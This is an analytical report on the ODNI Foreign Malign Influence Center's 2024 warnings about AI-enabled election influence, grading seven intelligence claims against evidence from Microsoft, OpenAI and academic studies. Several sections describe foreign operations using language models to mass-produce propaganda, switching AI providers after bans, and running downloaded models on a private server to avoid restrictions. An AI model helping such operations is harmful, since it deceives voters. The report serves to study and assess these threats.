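# The ODNI Foreign Malign Influence Center's record on AI-enabled election interference

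## The center and what it said about AI in 2024

The Foreign Malign Influence Center was a small unit of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The center gathered the agencies' intelligence on foreign governments' attempts to sway American politics. In 2024, it led the government's public warnings about foreign influence on the presidential election. ODNI announced in August 2025 that it would dismantle the center.

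The 2024 presidential election was the first since generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) became cheap and easy to use. Many people feared deepfakes, which are recordings or pictures made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they never did. Intelligence officials took this fear seriously, but their main judgment was that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations and had not revolutionized them. Checking that judgment requires separating how foreign actors used AI from how many people their material reached and whether it changed anyone's beliefs or vote. The officials almost entirely addressed how foreign actors used AI.

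### A small office with a wide mandate

Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Response Center in December 2019 and dropped "Response" from its name three years later. The 2019 law followed a joint finding by intelligence agencies that Russia had tried to influence the 2016 election. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024), also points to a wider worry that foreign governments could use tools such as AI to run disinformation campaigns.

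The center's mandate was broad on paper. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Foreign Malign Influence Center* gives it analysts from every intelligence agency and access to all the government's intelligence on foreign malign influence, and makes it the primary organization for analyzing that intelligence. The law requires it to warn federal policymakers and Congress, but not the public. It defines foreign malign influence as a hostile effort by or for a foreign government, open or covert, to influence US policy, elections or public opinion. It names Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and lets the center's director add others. The Director of National Intelligence may close the center only after the end of 2028 and after explaining to Congress who will take over its work.

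The center opened nearly three years later, on September 23, 2022, according to ODNI's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* page. Jessica Brandt, who had run policy for an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, became its first permanent director in late 2023. The Record's *ODNI appoints new election security leader ahead of presidential race* (2024) put the staff at roughly a dozen. That is very few people for such a mandate, but the center's job was to integrate intelligence that other agencies collected.

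The center also housed the Election Threats Executive, the official who coordinates the agencies' work on election security. The post dates from 2019 and moved into the center in 2022. In 2024 the executive was also the center's deputy chief.

### Influence, interference and whose judgments these were

Officials distinguished election influence from election interference. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024) defined election influence as a foreign government's effort to shape an election's outcome or undermine democratic processes. Election interference is an effort to degrade or disrupt the country's ability to hold the election. At a briefing on July 9, officials said interference included any attempt to stop the country from accurately recording votes and declaring a winner, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Under these definitions, hacking a vote-counting system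 is interference, while a fake video of someone destroying ballots is influence because it targets confidence in the count rather than the count itself.

Everything officials said about AI in 2024 concerned influence rather than interference, but news coverage often blurred the two. Fox News reported the July briefing as a warning that Russia had launched a plan to "interfere", although an official had told reporters that the agencies had not seen any country planning to disrupt the election.

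The center coordinated and published judgments that the intelligence agencies shared, and its written updates present them as the views of "the IC", the intelligence community. In October ODNI also released a partly redacted memorandum on what foreign actors might do between the close of voting and the inauguration. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024) identifies it as the work of a different body, the National Intelligence Council, which leads analysis across the agencies. Manes (2024), in *Intelligence Briefing Outlines Foreign Influence Threats to U.S. Elections*, dates the release to October 22.

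Much of the record consists of phone briefings that unnamed ODNI officials gave to reporters. Some of what they said went further than the documents, and these differences affect what counts as the agencies' agreed position.

### The statements, May to November

In Senate testimony on May 15, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said generative AI was helping foreign actors produce authentic-seeming messages more efficiently, at greater scale and in more languages (Haines, 2024, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*). She said it was also making attribution harder, which means finding that a named foreign actor is behind a piece of content or an operation. Her example was Slovakia, where, two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, someone released a fake audio recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote. The candidate lost a very close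 race, but Haines did not claim that the recording caused the loss.

The regular public updates began with a briefing on July 9. An official there called AI "a malign influence accelerant", a phrase that officials then repeated all year, and said that foreign actors were using it to tailor synthetic content more quickly and convincingly. Most of the evidence came from abroad. The Washington Times reported that the agencies thought China was probably behind dozens of videos in Taiwan in which AI-generated newscasters read from a book of alleged scandals about a former president. In India, millions of people had clicked on AI-generated ads showing politicians, though the newspaper did not tie the ads to any foreign government. According to WRTV's *Intelligence officials warn Russia is a 'preeminent threat' to US elections* (2024), an official also told reporters that Russia was using AI to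 create voice messages in American Southern or Midwestern accents.

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) does not mention AI, though two passages may well refer to it. In one, the agencies write that a technology company based in China was working with Chinese government entities on covert online influence, in part "to more efficiently create content that also connects with local audiences". In the other, they describe Russian influence-for-hire firms using "improved tools" to tailor content for Americans.

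ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024), released on September 6, mentioned AI again in half a sentence, listing "using AI to help publish inauthentic news articles" among Iran's methods. The agencies also reported that foreign actors were increasing their activity and that nobody had yet tried to interfere in the conduct of the election.

The fullest statement came on September 23, two years to the day after the center opened. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) is mostly about AI. Its main finding is that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but that the agencies had not so far seen it revolutionize them. Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024) quotes an official on the press call as saying that "information operations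 are the threat, and AI is an enabler." The official also told reporters that what the agencies had earlier seen in foreign elections "is now happening here."

According to the update, Russia had generated the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, in line with its wider effort to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris. Iran had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles, in English and Spanish, aimed at voters across the political spectrum. The update said China was using AI, including AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures, to shape global opinion of China and intensify American disputes over drugs, immigration and abortion. China was not using AI in operations aimed at US election outcomes.

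Some of the fakery did not involve AI. The agencies said Russian actors were behind a staged video in which a woman falsely claimed to be the victim of a hit-and-run by Harris, and the official confirmed on the call that it was not made with AI. Russian actors had also altered recordings of Harris's speeches, but it is unclear from Michigan Public's account whether they used AI or conventional editing tools.

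The update also set out what the danger depended on. For AI content to become a serious risk to the election, foreign actors would have to deal with three barriers:

- getting past the restrictions built into many AI tools, and staying undetected
- developing sophisticated models of their own
- targeting the content strategically and spreading it

The written text lists these barriers without indicating how far anyone had got in overcoming them. On the call, the official told reporters, "Foreign actors are behind in each of these three areas" (Lyngaas, 2024, *US intel says AI is boosting, but not revolutionizing, foreign efforts*; The Washington Times, 2024).

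The update also differs from the official's remark, as quoted by The Washington Times, in joining the three barriers with "and" rather than "or". Read strictly, "and" makes the risk depend on overcoming all three, and "or" on overcoming any one. Neither fits very well. An actor with a good model of its own does not need to get around the restrictions on someone else's, so overcoming either of the first two barriers seems to be enough to produce convincing content. The third is a separate problem that every operation has to solve, whether or not it uses AI.

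ODNI added little on AI in October. Its *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) does not mention AI. The center's October primer repeats the "accelerant" wording and warns that foreign actors "may create deep fakes of politicians". With fifteen days left, the agencies predicted in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) that foreign actors would step up their efforts before the vote, above all on social media, and that some of the posts were "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced". On November 4, in a joint statement with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), ODNI again expected activity to intensify through election day and in the following weeks. By then the three agencies were also publicly attributing particular fake videos to Russia.

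### Seven claims

Put together, the statements come to seven claims that outside evidence can test.

1. AI improves and speeds up foreign influence operations but has not revolutionized them. The agencies never defined "revolutionize", so anyone testing this has to choose a threshold, such as a kind of operation that was impossible before, or a jump in reach that AI explains. The claim also carries a date. "Thus far" meant up to September 23, 2024.

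2. Russia made the most AI content about the election, and made it in text, image, audio and video. The written comparison covers only the three countries that the agencies were tracking most closely. Press reports widened it to all foreign powers, as in TimesLIVE's *Russia produced most AI content to sway presidential vote* (2024).

3. Iran used AI to help produce social media posts and fake news articles, in English and Spanish.

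4. China used AI in its wider influence operations but not to affect US election outcomes. This is stronger than it looks. The agencies were also reporting in September and October that China was trying to influence congressional and other lower-level races, so the claim implies that China was doing so without AI. The official was more careful on the call, and told reporters that the agencies were "not yet seeing" such use.

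5. Foreign actors were behind on all three barriers. This one rests on the official's spoken remark, and "behind" has no stated reference point. It could mean behind the leading AI companies, or behind where the agencies had expected these actors to be, or simply short of what a dangerous operation would need.

6. Foreign actors were also using less sophisticated methods, such as staged videos and ordinary editing, and were using AI to touch up real material as well as to generate new material.

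7. Foreign influence activity would intensify before election day, and some of the posts would involve AI. Officials made the first half of this forecast as early as July and repeated it in September, October and November. They did not predict that AI's share of the activity would grow.

### What the statements left out

The first gap is the lack of numbers. "Most" in claim 2 is a ranking without quantities, and TimesLIVE notes that the official gave no volume for Russia's AI content. The agencies published no count of AI-generated items, the accounts that posted them or the people who saw them. They also did not identify any Russian AI content that an outsider could examine. The two Russian examples in the September update are the staged hit-and-run video, which was not made with AI, and the altered Harris speeches, which may not have been.

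The agencies also did not say how confident they were in their judgments about AI. Intelligence analysts usually separate how likely something is from how much confidence they have in the evidence for it, and the agencies use that vocabulary elsewhere in these documents. In the late October update, they were "increasingly confident" that Russian actors were considering, and in some cases carrying out, influence efforts timed with the election. The National Intelligence Council's memorandum, in the text that ODNI (2024) released, often uses "we assess", "probably" and "almost certainly". The statements about AI contain one "likely", in the October forecast, and no confidence level. This omission matters most for the central judgment, "has not seen it revolutionize such operations", because its reliability depends on how well the agencies could have detected AI use, which they did not discuss.

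The agencies addressed reach in only one clause of the September update, writing that the degree to which Russia's AI content "has been released and spread online varies". Some of that content may therefore never have been released. Lyngaas recalls that operatives working for China and Iran prepared AI fakes for the 2020 election and then chose not to use them. The audience figures in press coverage of the September call come from other sources. Lyngaas cites Microsoft for the 1.5 million views that another Russian-made video drew on X.

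The agencies did not estimate in any of their 2024 updates whether foreign material, AI-made or not, had changed anyone's beliefs or vote. The closest they came was the sentence about the three barriers, which concerns a risk that might grow later. "Accelerant" describes how fast and how well foreign actors could produce their material, so the word would be accurate whether that material influenced many voters or none.

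## How accurate the judgments were

Evidence about a foreign influence operation can concern five stages: making content, spreading it, reach (how many people saw it), persuasion (whether it changed what they believe or want to do) and votes. The seven claims are almost entirely about the first two. A finding that AI swayed few voters in 2024 would not show that the agencies were right, because AI could revolutionize how fast a foreign government produces fakes without persuading anyone. Evidence on reach is more useful, since a jump in reach is one thing that "revolutionize" could mean.

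The claims don't include probabilities, so they can't be scored like weather forecasts. They can only be graded coarsely, as supported, partly supported, contradicted or untestable.

### Faster production

The best evidence that AI speeds up propaganda comes from one website, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet. It helped spread the stories of Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that makes false videos and passes them through influencers and fake news sites. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site's posts and studied the 22,889 articles it ran between April and November 2023. Until September 20, the site copied stories word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. From then on, it used a language model to rewrite stories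 from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators left some of the model's notes in the published text, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3.

After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The researchers left the two months just before the switch out of the baseline because the site had slowed down then. The site also covered a wider range of topics after the switch. The researchers cannot rule out that something else at the outlet, such as its staff or budget, changed at the same time.

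They also tested persuasion in a survey experiment. 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site ran before the switch and ten from afterward. Both sets moved readers toward the articles' arguments. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So AI let the operators produce more propaganda of about the same quality. The experiment does not show how many people would have read DC Weekly on their own.

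Wack and colleagues think that the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real, so that the operation could use it to plant more than a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one of these stories, about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. If Wack and colleagues are right, AI took over the most tedious part of the job, and "accelerant" describes it well.

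OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes a similar saving in labor. An operation called A2Z used OpenAI's models to run about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, in at least eleven languages. OpenAI's investigators thought this would probably have taken a large team of trolls before AI. Russia had such a team around the 2016 election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), the Internet Research Agency at its height had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, and they reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. The largest following OpenAI found for any A2Z account on X was 222. AI reduced the labor needed to run such an operation, but operations of this kind were already possible without it.

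### The fakes that traveled were mostly simple

Microsoft's analysts had reached a view similar to the agencies' five months before the September update. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) reported that Russia, Iran and China had all used generative AI since the previous summer, and that the results had rarely spread widely. Fake news stories with a real outlet's logo drew several times more views than any fully synthetic video the analysts had assessed. Adding a little AI-generated material to real footage worked better than generating the whole video, and fake audio was more convincing than fake video.

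Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) reported that by August nearly all the actors Microsoft tracked had tried AI, and many had "pivoted back" to simple edits, misdescribed material and borrowed logos. This is good evidence for claim 6, on less sophisticated methods. It also suggests that the operators, who had good reason to want AI to work, were not impressed with it.

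Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) compares two Russian videos about Kamala Harris. The staged hit-and-run video got millions of impressions across social media. A deepfake in which an AI-generated voice has Harris say that Donald Trump could not "even die with dignity" got tens of thousands of views on X. The comparison involves only two videos, which spread through different channels, so it cannot show that the deepfake did badly because it was a deepfake.

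OpenAI's investigators started with the accounts that generated the content. By October 2024 they had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, four of which had produced some election content. They placed all four in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The one most relevant to the US election was Storm-2035, an Iranian operation with five fake news sites, a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reports that most of its posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. After the vote, OpenAI (2024) reported no evidence that any operation aimed at the US election had gone viral or built a lasting audience through its models.

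The most widely spread deception described in the October report was a hoax about AI. Someone, probably in the United States, faked an error message that made an X account look like a Russian bot that had run out of ChatGPT credit.

Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding that it did little harm. But outsiders reached a similar conclusion about the campaign as a whole. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief (PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*).

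### How common AI content was

Estimates of how much AI content voters could have seen differ widely, mostly because researchers counted different things. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran automated detectors on the text and images in 24.7 million tweets about the election from July through September 2024. They classified about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated. Ten percent of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images.

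The figure for text is uncertain because false alarms could make up much of the 1.4% of tweets that the detector flagged. The detector scored 0.96 out of 1 on a validation set (on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 4% of human tweets. The real false-alarm rate on X must have been lower, since the detector flagged only 1.4% of tweets in total. An error of this size would matter less for the image figure, which is larger.

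Meta, by contrast, reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's elections. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted every AI image, including jokes and obvious cartoons, while Meta counted only items a fact-checker had picked out and rated. Neither figure covers only foreign operations, so neither directly tests the agencies' claims.

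In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a WIRED database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They identified each case's purpose and estimated the cost of making something similar without AI. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make by other means. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, quotes these findings and agrees with them. They support the second half of claim 1, that AI had not revolutionized influence operations, at least for the kind of fake that journalists notice and report. They are less useful for judging bulk text like DC Weekly's, where the savings come from producing thousands of items that are each cheap to make.

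AI may also increase engagement when combined with the meme format. *The Meme Is the Message*, an analysis of 239,526 Instagram images from the campaign, found that being a meme predicted engagement better than being AI-generated did, but that AI-generated memes got additional engagement from the combination.

### Russia, Iran and China

Outside evidence supports the part of claim 2 about Russia's range, though unevenly. Russian operations used AI for text at DC Weekly and for Harris's voice in the deepfake. *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024), a review by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, adds that Storm-1516's organizer used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 3 to help build more than 160 fake websites. The evidence for AI-generated video is weaker, since Microsoft described the Harris deepfake only as "AI-enhanced".

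Nobody outside government can check the agencies' judgment that Russia made the most AI content about the US election. Microsoft's April report described China's growing use of AI as the point where it "diverges from Russia", but that passage was about influence campaigns in general.

The claim about Iran (claim 3) is the easiest to confirm because it matches OpenAI's findings almost word for word. OpenAI's investigators found Storm-2035 generating articles and social media comments about the election, in English and Spanish, with accounts posing as both progressives and conservatives.

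The judgment about China is harder to assess. China's use of AI in wider operations is well documented, and includes AI-generated images that accounts linked to the Communist Party posted during the 2023 wildfires on Maui. Its use of AI in the congressional races is less certain. Microsoft's October report describes a Chinese network, Taizi Flood, attacking several Republican members of Congress, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose Democratic opponent it promoted. The report does not mention AI in these campaigns, but Taizi Flood is another name for Spamouflage, which the April report had called one of the most prolific users of AI content in influence operations. Claim 4 is true only if the network did not use AI in its campaigns about American candidates. That is possible, but no public evidence confirms it or rules it out.

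### The three barriers

Claim 5, the official's remark that foreign actors were behind on all three barriers, holds up worst.

The restrictions built into AI tools did little to stop influence operations from generating text. DC Weekly, Storm-2035 and A2Z all got the text they wanted from OpenAI's models. Restrictions did more to limit images of candidates. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden in the month before the election, though these requests came from all kinds of users. Staying undetected was harder than generating text. The known operations all failed to do so, but any operations that escaped detection would be missing from this record.

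Detection did not always end an operation, either. A2Z's accounts stopped posting after OpenAI banned the operation in June. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI traced A2Z to the United States, so it is not a clear foreign case, but foreign operations could also switch AI providers.

An actor can avoid the second barrier, developing a sophisticated model, by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer without its maker seeing how it is used. The actor does not have to evade a company's restrictions either. Such models were easy to get in 2024. Chen and colleagues used four models to write imitation election tweets for training their detector, and one of them was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer.

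At least one Russian organization seems to have taken this route. On December 31, 2024, the Treasury Department sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow group that worked with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the group used generative AI to quickly produce disinformation for a network of at least 100 fake news sites. It built its own server to host the AI tools, to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it. The GRU helped pay for the server and the rent on the apartment that housed it.

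The Treasury did not name the models on that server, so we can only infer that they were downloaded. Someone could plausibly run a downloaded model on a server in a rented apartment, but is very unlikely to have developed a sophisticated one there. The official may well have been right that Russia was behind in building its own models, but that mattered much less than the list of barriers implied.

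On spreading content, "behind" fits most of the operations that OpenAI and Microsoft described, but not Storm-1516. Besides the hit-and-run video, a video accusing Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault drew nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours in October. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence, and researchers disagreed about how much it had been manipulated. So an operation that already used AI to fill its websites could also reach millions of people. It mostly spread staged videos, but could have spread better AI fakes the same way once it had them.

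### Hidden operations and shared leads

Company reports cover only the operations that the companies caught. OpenAI cannot see what someone does with another firm's model or on a private server, and FDD's reviewers acknowledge that researchers may have missed the more sophisticated operations. A later discovery illustrates what they could have missed. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) describes nearly 400 pages of documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a company with ties to the Chinese government, had run sophisticated AI-driven propaganda campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

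This objection does the most damage to the ranking in claim 2 and the denial in claim 4, because an operation can easily hide how much content it makes. Secretly reaching millions of Americans is much harder, so the finding of low reach is more reliable. The main exception is private messages and phone calls, where Microsoft's analysts thought fakes worked better because no crowd was present to spot them. In their central judgment, the agencies wrote only that they had "not seen" AI revolutionize influence operations. An undetected operation would not make that statement false, but it would make it much less reassuring.

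A second objection is that the sources were not independent. Microsoft exposed some of Storm-2035's websites on August 9. OpenAI used that lead to find the ChatGPT accounts, shared what it had learned with government and industry, and published its findings on August 16. ODNI's September 6 update then listed AI-assisted news articles among Iran's methods. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, or they may have been repeating OpenAI's findings. Microsoft also wrote in its October report that the agencies had "confirmed" its finding about the hit-and-run video, which it had published six days before their attribution. Such exchanges were routine enough that CISA, the FBI and the State Department had offices for them. All three have since cut those offices back, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

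Microsoft and OpenAI each contributed evidence on Iran. Microsoft had found websites, and OpenAI added the account records of the people generating the text. Even so, the agreement on Iran should count as one well-documented finding rather than three. The evidence that AI speeds up production does not depend on the shared leads, because Wack and colleagues took their data directly from DC Weekly in 2023, before the agencies had made any of these claims.

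### The agencies' own review and the verdicts

In 2025, the intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of the 2024 election. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites people familiar with the assessment, who said that Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns, that Russia's was the most significant and that China targeted specific races. The article gives no finding on AI, so it cannot confirm or overturn the 2024 judgments. The agencies were supposed to declassify a version of the assessment in 2025 but had not done so as of September 23, 2026. The same sources expected a release soon.

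The forecast in claim 7 came true, but it was an easy one to make. Taizi Flood stepped up its campaigns in September, another Russian operation turned to the US election at about the same time, and an Iranian one resumed in October after four months of silence. Some of the late activity used AI, for example in a fake recording of the FBI director alleging voter fraud. In April, Microsoft had predicted the same rise, and there was little reason to expect foreign activity to fall as the vote approached.

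| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI speeds up influence operations but has not revolutionized them | Supported | DC Weekly's output rose 2.4-fold, and no known AI-based operation gained unusual reach |
| 2. Russia made the most AI election content, in four media | Partly supported | Good examples exist for text, images and audio, but the ranking is untestable |
| 3. Iran used AI for posts and fake articles in English and Spanish | Supported | OpenAI found the accounts that generated them |
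| 4. China used AI, but not to affect US election outcomes | Partly supported | The wider use is well documented, but its absence from congressional races is untestable |
| 5. Foreign actors were behind on all three barriers | Partly supported | Most AI content spread poorly, but restrictions rarely stopped text and nobody needed to build a model |
| 6. Foreign actors also used simpler methods and AI touch-ups | Supported | Microsoft saw many actors return to simple manipulation |
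| 7. Activity would intensify, with some AI content | Supported | Several operations stepped up in September and October, though no one published a full count |

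## What the center's warnings changed

The center's warnings could have influenced press coverage, the actions of officials and social media platforms, public belief, or government policy. There is some direct evidence on the press and platforms, but only indirect evidence on belief. The largest policy change was the dismantling of the center itself, which the 2024 warnings probably did not cause. An ODNI official told reporters in June 2024 that it was "impossible to measure" whether an exposed influence campaign had succeeded, according to The Cyber Post (2024).

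### How an operation became public

The process began when an analyst at one of the 18 intelligence agencies noticed suspected foreign activity. Career officials in charge of election security at the agencies then decided whether to "nominate" it for review, The Washington Times (2024) reported. ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* describes the next steps:

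1. ODNI convened a Credibility Assessment Group, with experts from several agencies, to judge the intelligence.
2. Where appropriate, an Experts Group considered whether to notify anyone, and whether to do so privately or publicly. Its members were senior officials from those agencies and from the Departments of Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security.
3. If the Experts Group recommended a private notice, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security delivered it.
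4. If it recommended a public notice, the Director of National Intelligence convened a Leaders Group of cabinet secretaries and agency heads. They decided whether to go public, what to say and which agency would say it.

To qualify for a notice, the intelligence had to point to a foreign actor and be severe, specific and actionable. Officials also weighed the risk to their intelligence sources and whether a notice would make the foreign operation less effective. The rules barred partisan considerations and any intent to censor political speech.

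The whole process took about a week on average, or less than a day in an emergency. Senators had criticized it as a "bureaucratic nightmare". By June 2024 it had produced only one public warning, about threatening emails that Iranian hackers sent to voters before the 2020 election. Private notices to campaigns, companies and others had become more common, but officials would not say how many there had been.

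The process was better suited to establishing who made something than whether it was true. Haines had told senators that she did not want to decide for voters what was fact and what was fiction.

### Six weeks of attributions

Between September 23 and November 4, officials publicly blamed Russia for a series of fakes.

| Case | Posting date | First public link to Russia | Federal attribution | Reported reach | AI use |
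|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged hit-and-run video about Harris | September 2 | Microsoft, September 17 | September 23 | 1.8 million views for one X post | No |
| False claims about Walz | About October 16 (video) | Clemson University, before October 22 | October 22 | 4.3 million views for one X post | Disputed |
| Bucks County ballot video | October 24 | Clemson, October 24 | October 25 | Hundreds of thousands of views on X | No sign of it |
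| Georgia voter video | October 31 | Clemson and Georgia officials, October 31 | November 1 | 830,000 views for one X post | No sign of it |
| Election-eve statement, on an Arizona fraud video and a false article | Shortly before November 4 | Unclear | November 4 | No figure | Not mentioned |

The reach figures are rough. Czopek and Tuquero's *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash* (2024), New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. intel officials say Russia is behind attempts to smear Tim Walz* (2024) and NTD's *Georgia Secretary of State Says Video Alleging Voter Fraud Is Fake* (2024) each give a figure for a single post, so the total audiences were presumably larger.

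Someone outside the federal government publicly linked each of the first four cases to Russia before the agencies did. Microsoft was first on the Harris video. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, was first on the other three, joined by state officials in the Georgia case. The agencies may have known earlier and needed time to clear a statement.

The delay in attribution shrank from three weeks to about a day. The fake San Francisco TV station behind the Harris story had been offline for almost three weeks when officials named Russia. Analysts worked through a weekend on the Walz case, Lyngaas reported in *US intel assesses Russian operatives behind fake video* (2024). By late October, Storm-1516's style and favorite accounts were familiar, which probably made attribution easier.

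Officials did not say that Russia had used AI in any of these cases. Two digital forensics professors, Hany Farid and Siwei Lyu, examined the Harris, Bucks County and Georgia videos for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found no sign of AI. AAP FactCheck's *Deepfake or cheapfake* concluded that the Walz video used either an impersonator or AI, and the agencies reported only "several indicators of manipulation". So the general warnings about AI would have done little to help voters recognize the fakes that officials exposed. Someone who checked the Bucks County video for the usual glitches of a deepfake would have found none and might have trusted it more.

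### The Bucks County video

The video appeared on X on the afternoon of October 24 and seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening mail ballots and tearing up those for Trump. Residents complained to the authorities, and a local police chief called the district attorney. Local election officials and law enforcement debunked the video within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024). The county's bipartisan election board said the envelopes were not its own, and the county Republican committee also called the video disinformation. The X user who had popularized the video deleted the post and shared posts calling it fake.

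Linvill blamed Storm-1516 the same day, Tuquero reported in *Video doesn't show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county* (2024). His main evidence was that the account that first posted the video on X had also shared the first Storm-1516 story his team tracked, in August 2023, as he told CyberScoop for *Pennsylvania officials rebut false voter fraud claims from home and abroad* (2024).

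ODNI, the FBI and CISA issued their statement on Friday night, a little more than a day after the video appeared. They wrote that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video and noted that local officials had already debunked it.

By then, anyone following the story could have known that the video was fake and that a leading researcher blamed Russia. The federal statement added confirmation from agencies with access to secret intelligence. That had some value, since Linvill had inferred the source from an account's history, the video's style and an actor's accent. But the agencies cited only "information available to the IC" and earlier Russian activity, so outsiders could not check their reasoning. The statement also came late in the video's spread, as Linvill had counted tens of thousands of shares within hours of its posting. The published view counts are totals, so they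 cannot show whether the statement reduced later viewing.

The agencies may have contributed more by exposing less prominent fakes. On November 1, ODNI, the FBI and CISA also exposed a video accusing someone linked to the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer (ODNI, 2024). On November 4, they exposed an article claiming that officials in swing states were planning fraud. They credited state officials with refuting the Georgia and Arizona videos but did not mention any earlier debunking of the bribe video or the article.

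### Press, platforms and the operators

The government was a major source for journalists and researchers tracking foreign interference. In October 2024, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, launched a database of public attributions. US government statements and actions accounted for half of the entries at launch, according to DFRLab's *What to expect from foreign threat actors following the 2024 US election* (2024). That half includes other agencies' work, and the database counts attributions rather than news stories. The center also committed to updates 100, 60, 30 and 15 days before the vote, which gave reporters regular occasions to cover the subject.

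More coverage of the Walz claims was not necessarily good, and the Harris campaign worried that it would amplify them. Testing this would require knowing how many people first heard the claims from a story debunking them, which the published accounts don't cover.

The clearest effect on a platform followed the federal statement about the Georgia video, in which a supposed Haitian immigrant boasts of voting twice. Facebook labeled the video to tell users that US intelligence officials had blamed Russian influence actors for it, as Michigan Public reported in *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024).

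X's response is harder to trace to the agencies. X said the posts broke its rules and that it was taking action, but Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, had already called on Elon Musk, X's owner, to take the video down. On election day X suspended several accounts that had shared Storm-1516 videos but did not confirm why. Tuquero wrote in *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* (2024) that Storm-1516's videos continued to do well on X even after federal agencies exposed the group's tactics.

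Exposure did not stop the operators. Storm-1516 followed the Harris video with the Walz, Bucks County and Georgia fakes, and on election day researchers linked it to another, about an assault at a Wisconsin polling place. Even seizing websites had limited effect. In September the Justice Department seized more than 30 domains that it said Moscow was directing. Within days, one of the affected Russian operations was moving its outlets to new addresses, Microsoft reported in *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024). Exposure may have worked better against a Chinese network, Storm-1852, some of whose accounts disappeared from social media after reports on its activity. The operators might have done more without the warnings, but nobody can observe what they would have done. Officials said in early September that it was too soon to tell whether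 public exposure would dissuade Russia or Iran, according to The Record's *In latest check-in, spy agencies describe 'ramp up' in election influence* (2024).

### Effects on belief

No published study appears to have tested the effect of the center's statements. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other warnings, and the results depend on whether a warning is about a specific item or fakes in general.

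Warnings about specific items tend to work, at least a little. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter* (2024) found in an experiment that labels on false posts lowered trust in them whether the label came from the platform, fact-checkers, an AI system or other users. The labels had small effects on sharing, and those from other users had no significant effect on it. Experimental evidence also suggests that alerts naming a foreign government as a post's source can reduce belief and sharing. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that labels often helped people remember which material was real and which was a deepfake.

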